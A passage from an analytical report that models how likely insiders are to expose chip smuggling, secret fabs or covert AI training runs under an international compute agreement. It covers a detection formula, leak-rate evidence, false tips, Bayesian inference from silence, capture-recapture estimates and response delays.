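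This estimate assumes that both governments want to find the chips and can send auditors into every important supplier. It is also a share of chips, not the chance of catching a particular violator. If it applied to the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000.

Estimates of chip smuggling can't provide the chance that covert compute is reported either, because Epoch AI had to assume a detection rate and CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases. Neither estimate separates what insiders reported from what customs officers or journalists found.

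### A formula for detection

Suppose *N* people know about a violation and recognise it as one. If each reports it at a rate of *r* per year, and officials act on and confirm a fraction *q* of the reports, the group produces confirmed reports at a rate of *N* × *r* × *q* per year.

Now divide the *T* years for which the violators need secrecy into many short intervals, each lasting Δ*t*. The chance of a confirmed report in any one interval is about *NrqΔt*, so the chance of none is 1 − *NrqΔt*. There are *T*/Δ*t* intervals, and if they are independent, the secret survives all of them with probability (1 − *NrqΔt*)^(*T*/Δ*t*). As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−*NrqT*), where exp means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The chance that at least one confirmed report arrives is therefore

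*P* = 1 − exp(−*NrqT*)

When *NrqT* is small, *P* is almost equal to it. The values in the table are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| Violation | *N* | *r* | *q* | *T* | *NrqT* | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling ring | 20 | 0.005 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.03 | 3% |
| Secret fab | 2,000 | 0.0005 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 | 59% |
| Secret fab, more reluctant staff | 2,000 | 0.00005 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.09 | 9% |
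| Secret fab, few who recognise the violation | 100 | 0.0005 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.045 | 4% |
| Two hidden servers | 3 | 0.005 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.0045 | 0.4% |

The fab is more likely to be reported than the smuggling ring, even though each of its staff is ten times less likely to talk, because it has a hundred times as many witnesses and needs secrecy for three times as long. However, *N* should count only the people who know that the work is illegal. If only 100 of the fab's 2,000 employees know this, the chance of a report falls from 59% to 4%. TSMC's engineers, for example, handled Huawei's dies for months, and most of them probably thought that the customer was genuine.

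Even public staff lists leave a wide range of plausible values for *N*. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts only 85 of GPT-4's 287 named contributors as core contributors. The number of useful witnesses to a covert training run could be below 85 or, if builders and suppliers are included, above 287.

For a reward programme to give a 90% chance of detection, *NrqT* would have to reach 2.3. In the ring, each member would need a reporting rate of about 0.38 a year instead of 0.005. Doubling both *r* and *q* would raise the ring's chance of detection only from 3% to 11%. At the fab with 2,000 witnesses, a reporting rate of 0.0013 a year would be enough, but that is 26 times the rate of the more reluctant staff.

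### What evidence could set the reporting rate

Polls are a poor guide to how many people would actually report covert compute. In Melman's 1958 survey, half the respondents in Britain, the least willing country, said they would report secret weapons work. If half the members of a smuggling ring reported it within a year, the chance of detection would be about 98%, even if officials confirmed only three in ten reports, and smuggling would hardly be worth trying.

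Actual behaviour is very different from this. Engineers on the Caribbean Princess had been dumping oil for about eight years before one of them reported it. If eight people in the engine room knew at any given time, that is one report in 64 person-years, or about 0.016 reports per person per year. A large cruise ship probably has more engineers, which would lower the rate. Including ships where nobody ever reported dumping would also lower the average.

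Corporate fraud is a better starting point, because the estimate that employees expose about 6% of all frauds allows for undiscovered ones. The number of people who know about a typical fraud is a guess. If 20 people know for two years, *r* × *q* is about 0.0015, the same as in the smuggling ring, but it falls to about 0.0003 if 100 people know.

The physicist David Grimes tried to measure the rate at which secrets leak directly in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He wanted to show that huge alleged conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, would have leaked long ago. He estimated the rate from three real secrets that had come out, using the number of people involved and the time each took to leak.

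| Secret | People | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Faulty forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

The calculation assumes that each secret had a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. For PRISM, this implies a chance of about 12% a year for the whole group of 30,000 people, or about four in a million a year for each person.

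These rates count leaks that succeeded, so they correspond to *r* × *q*, not *r* alone. For the secret fab in the table, *r* × *q* is 150 per million, which falls within Grimes's range. But that range is too wide to narrow the answer much. The fab's chance of detection over three years would be 2% at his lowest rate and 77% at his highest.

Grimes published a correction later in 2016. In the original version, the total chance of exposure could fall over time as the people who knew the secret died, which is impossible because an exposed secret can't become secret again. The risk has to be added up year by year, with fewer people contributing as time passes. The mistake doesn't affect the three rates in the table, because they assume a constant number of people.

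Correcting the formula could not fix the bias in the choice of cases. Grimes needed to know when each secret came out, so he could only use secrets that had come out, which makes leaks look more common than they are. His headcounts have the opposite effect, because they include many employees who probably knew nothing, and this lowers the estimated rate per person who knew. Nobody can say which error is larger. Each rate is also based on a single exposure, which is compatible with a rate about five times higher or 27 times lower (at 95% confidence).

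Old state secrets that historians can now study in detail would make a better sample. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, and the FBI checked the background of each one. Historians know of at least five who passed secrets to the Soviet Union despite this vetting. Over two years, that is about 20 per million workers a year. If only one worker in a hundred understood what the project was for, the rate among those workers was about 2,000 per million a year. However, the people who passed secrets were helping a wartime ally whose cause most of them believed in, and an engineer in a Chinese fab may feel no such loyalty to the US government.

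Cases in which nobody spoke are informative too, but only in large numbers. If a group produces no report in *N* × *T* person-years, the reporting rate is probably below 3 ÷ (*N* × *T*), again at 95% confidence. Suppose 200 people knew for a year that Huawei was behind Sophgo's orders and none told anyone. This would only show that the rate was below 0.015, which is three times the rate assumed for the smuggling ring. Showing that it was below 0.0005 would require 6,000 person-years of silence from people who definitely knew the secret.

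The fraction *q* is just as uncertain. Officials confirmed the Iraqi defector's report in 1991 and acted quickly on the Singapore tip, but at first they wrongly dismissed Kumagai and Markopolos. These four cases alone would suggest a value of 0.5, but the true figure is probably lower, because accurate tips that officials never followed up mostly go unrecorded. The value of *q* also depends heavily on access. A report about a building in China may be impossible to confirm from outside, while inspectors with the right to visit at short notice could check it in a day.

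### People in the same organisation do not decide independently

The formula treats 2,000 employees as 2,000 independent chances of a report. But they passed the same vetting, heard the same explanation of why the work was legal and saw what happened to the last person who complained, so if one is afraid to talk, the others probably are too.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody at the secret fab would ever report, and that otherwise each employee reports at twice the rate in the table, which keeps the average the same. The chance of detection then falls from 59% to 42%. If instead nine fabs in ten are silent and employees at the tenth report at ten times the rate in the table, the chance is about 10%. Hiring more people at a silent fab would not make detection more likely, because none of them would report either.

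Reports also tend to come in groups. Courts paid 12 crew members in the Overseas Shipholding case, but those crew members did not expose 12 separate secrets. Extra witnesses in one workplace can still raise *q*, because officials are more likely to believe several people with matching records. Officials should check, though, that the witnesses have not just repeated one another.

Outsiders who work on a project therefore raise the chance of a report more than the same number of insiders would. An electrician, an equipment supplier and a customs broker have different employers and did not go through the fab's vetting. Hiding a project can also require more outsiders. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a state that put a data centre under water to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one.

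### How false tips lower the chance

False tips take up investigators' time. Suppose an agency can investigate 100 reports a year and can't tell true ones from false ones in advance. If it receives 20 true reports and 180 false ones, it investigates half of them, including about 10 true ones. If an advertising campaign then raises the totals to 30 true reports and 570 false ones, the agency can investigate only one report in six, including about five true ones. The campaign has raised *r* by half but cut *q* by two-thirds.

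Better sorting can prevent this. Serial numbers, photographs and shipping records allow an agency to pick out the strongest reports within minutes.

Investigators can also confirm a false tip by mistake. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 tips are true. If investigators confirm 30% of the true tips and just 1% of the false ones, they will have confirmed 6 real violations and about 10 imaginary ones, so acting on all 16 would mean accusing more innocent parties than guilty ones. The Curveball case showed how much damage one false report can do when a government finds it plausible.

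The danger is much smaller if confirmation means finding the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests paying whistleblowers only when others can independently confirm what they say, much as the Allied Commission did in Germany. When the evidence is ambiguous, it recommends first asking for clarification, then closely examining the organisation or site. This takes longer, but it gives an innocent government a chance to clear itself before anyone accuses it.

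### What silence shows

If no insider has reported a secret fab, there is less reason to think that one exists. How much less depends on *P*. Suppose analysts initially put the chance of a secret fab at 20%, and three years pass without a confirmed report. Their new estimate should be

0.2 × (1 − *P*) ÷ [0.2 × (1 − *P*) + 0.8]

The numerator is the chance that a fab exists and nobody has exposed it. The denominator adds the chance that there is no fab, in which case there is nothing to expose. The formula assumes that officials never confirm a false tip. If *P* is 59%, the estimated chance that a fab exists falls from 20% to about 9%. If *P* is 9%, it only falls to about 19%, so three years without an exposure are almost no evidence against a fab.

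They would not know which value of *P* was right. If they thought the two equally likely, their estimate would fall to 14%. This uncertainty would also make a longer wait less informative, because each year without a report could mean either that there is no fab or that a fab's staff would not report it. After six years of silence, the estimate would be 4% if they knew that *P* had started at the higher value, but 11% if they were still unsure.

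Public silence is weaker still, because officials may be keeping a report secret while they investigate.

Private interviews would make a lack of reports more informative. An employee who never contacts an inspector may be content, afraid or unaware that the office exists, whereas one who meets an inspector alone and confirms the company's declarations has at least had a safe opportunity to object. This only works if the inspectors choose whom to meet, because otherwise the government could send only loyal employees.

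### Using overlap to estimate unseen cases

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then catching a second batch. If half the fish in the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about half the population. The same method can estimate how many smuggling cases nobody has found, by treating the cases reported in tips as the first catch and the cases found through another source, such as customs data, as the second.

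Suppose tips reveal 12 cases, customs data reveal 15, and 6 of these cases appear on both lists. The estimated total is

12 × 15 ÷ 6 = 30

The two lists together contain 21 different cases out of an estimated total of 30, so about nine remain unseen. The estimate is very unstable when the overlap is small. If the lists shared one case instead of six, the estimated total would be 180.

The method assumes that finding a case through one channel does not change its chance of being found through the other. This assumption is often wrong. Customs officers may search a shipment because an informant told them about it, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The overlap is too small, and the estimate too high, if an agency closes a case after a tip and stops customs officers from pursuing it.

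Differences in case size can distort the estimate even when the channels never share information. Imagine 100 smuggling cases, 20 large and 80 small. Tips find 60% of the large ones and 5% of the small ones, and customs data independently find the same shares. Each channel finds 16 cases, and about 7.4 cases appear on both lists. The formula then estimates a total of about 35, roughly a third of the true number, because both channels tend to find the same large cases.

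Estimating large and small cases separately would fix this in theory. It gives the correct total of 20 for the large cases. For the small ones, the expected overlap between the two channels is only 0.2 cases, so in most years there would be no overlap and no usable estimate. No calculation can recover cases that neither channel could find, such as a fab whose staff never talk and whose equipment never crosses a border.

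The public record is too sparse for such an estimate, since officials have clearly explained the origin of only one of the eight recent smuggling cases. BIS could make a better estimate from its own files if it recorded which channels had flagged a company before staff shared information. Megaspeed would be a useful test. American and Singaporean officials were both investigating it by early 2025, but it isn't clear whether they came to suspect it independently.

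### Cases, chips and deadlines

In the example with 100 smuggling cases, the two channels together find about a quarter of the cases, but about 72% of the chips if each large case involves 10,000 chips and each small one 500. Both figures are correct, so an agency that wanted a bigger budget or a better reputation could quote whichever figure helped it more.

A programme can also have regular successes to announce while detecting only a small share of smuggling rings. If there were 100 rings like the one in the table, whistleblowers would expose about three a year, and about 97 would carry on. The programme would have a 95% chance of at least one success each year.

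For an agreement that bans large training runs, the size of the biggest hidden cluster matters more than either percentage. The 300,000 chips left over from the AI Futures Project's estimate would be much more dangerous in three buildings than spread across ten thousand. But scattering chips is no longer a complete safeguard. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run.

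Detection also has to come early. Wasil and colleagues define an early warning as one that arrives before a country gains a meaningful advantage from breaking the rules. If officials need *D* years to act on a report, only reports made in the first *T* − *D* years arrive in time, so the chance of timely detection is 1 − exp[−*Nrq*(*T* − *D*)].

If the secret fab will deliver its first useful chips after three years and officials take 17 months to act, as they did after Kumagai's letter, the chance of stopping it in time falls from 59% to 38%. If they take 46 months, as in the ZTE case, the chance is zero. A covert training run leaves even less time. With 200 people who know, a reporting rate of 0.005 and a run that lasts three months, the chance of stopping it in time is about 7% even if officials respond instantly.

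Faster investigations can therefore help almost as much as more reports. With a delay of 17 months, doubling the reporting rate at the fab would raise the chance of timely detection from 38% to 61%. Cutting the delay to three months without changing the reporting rate would instead raise it to 56%.
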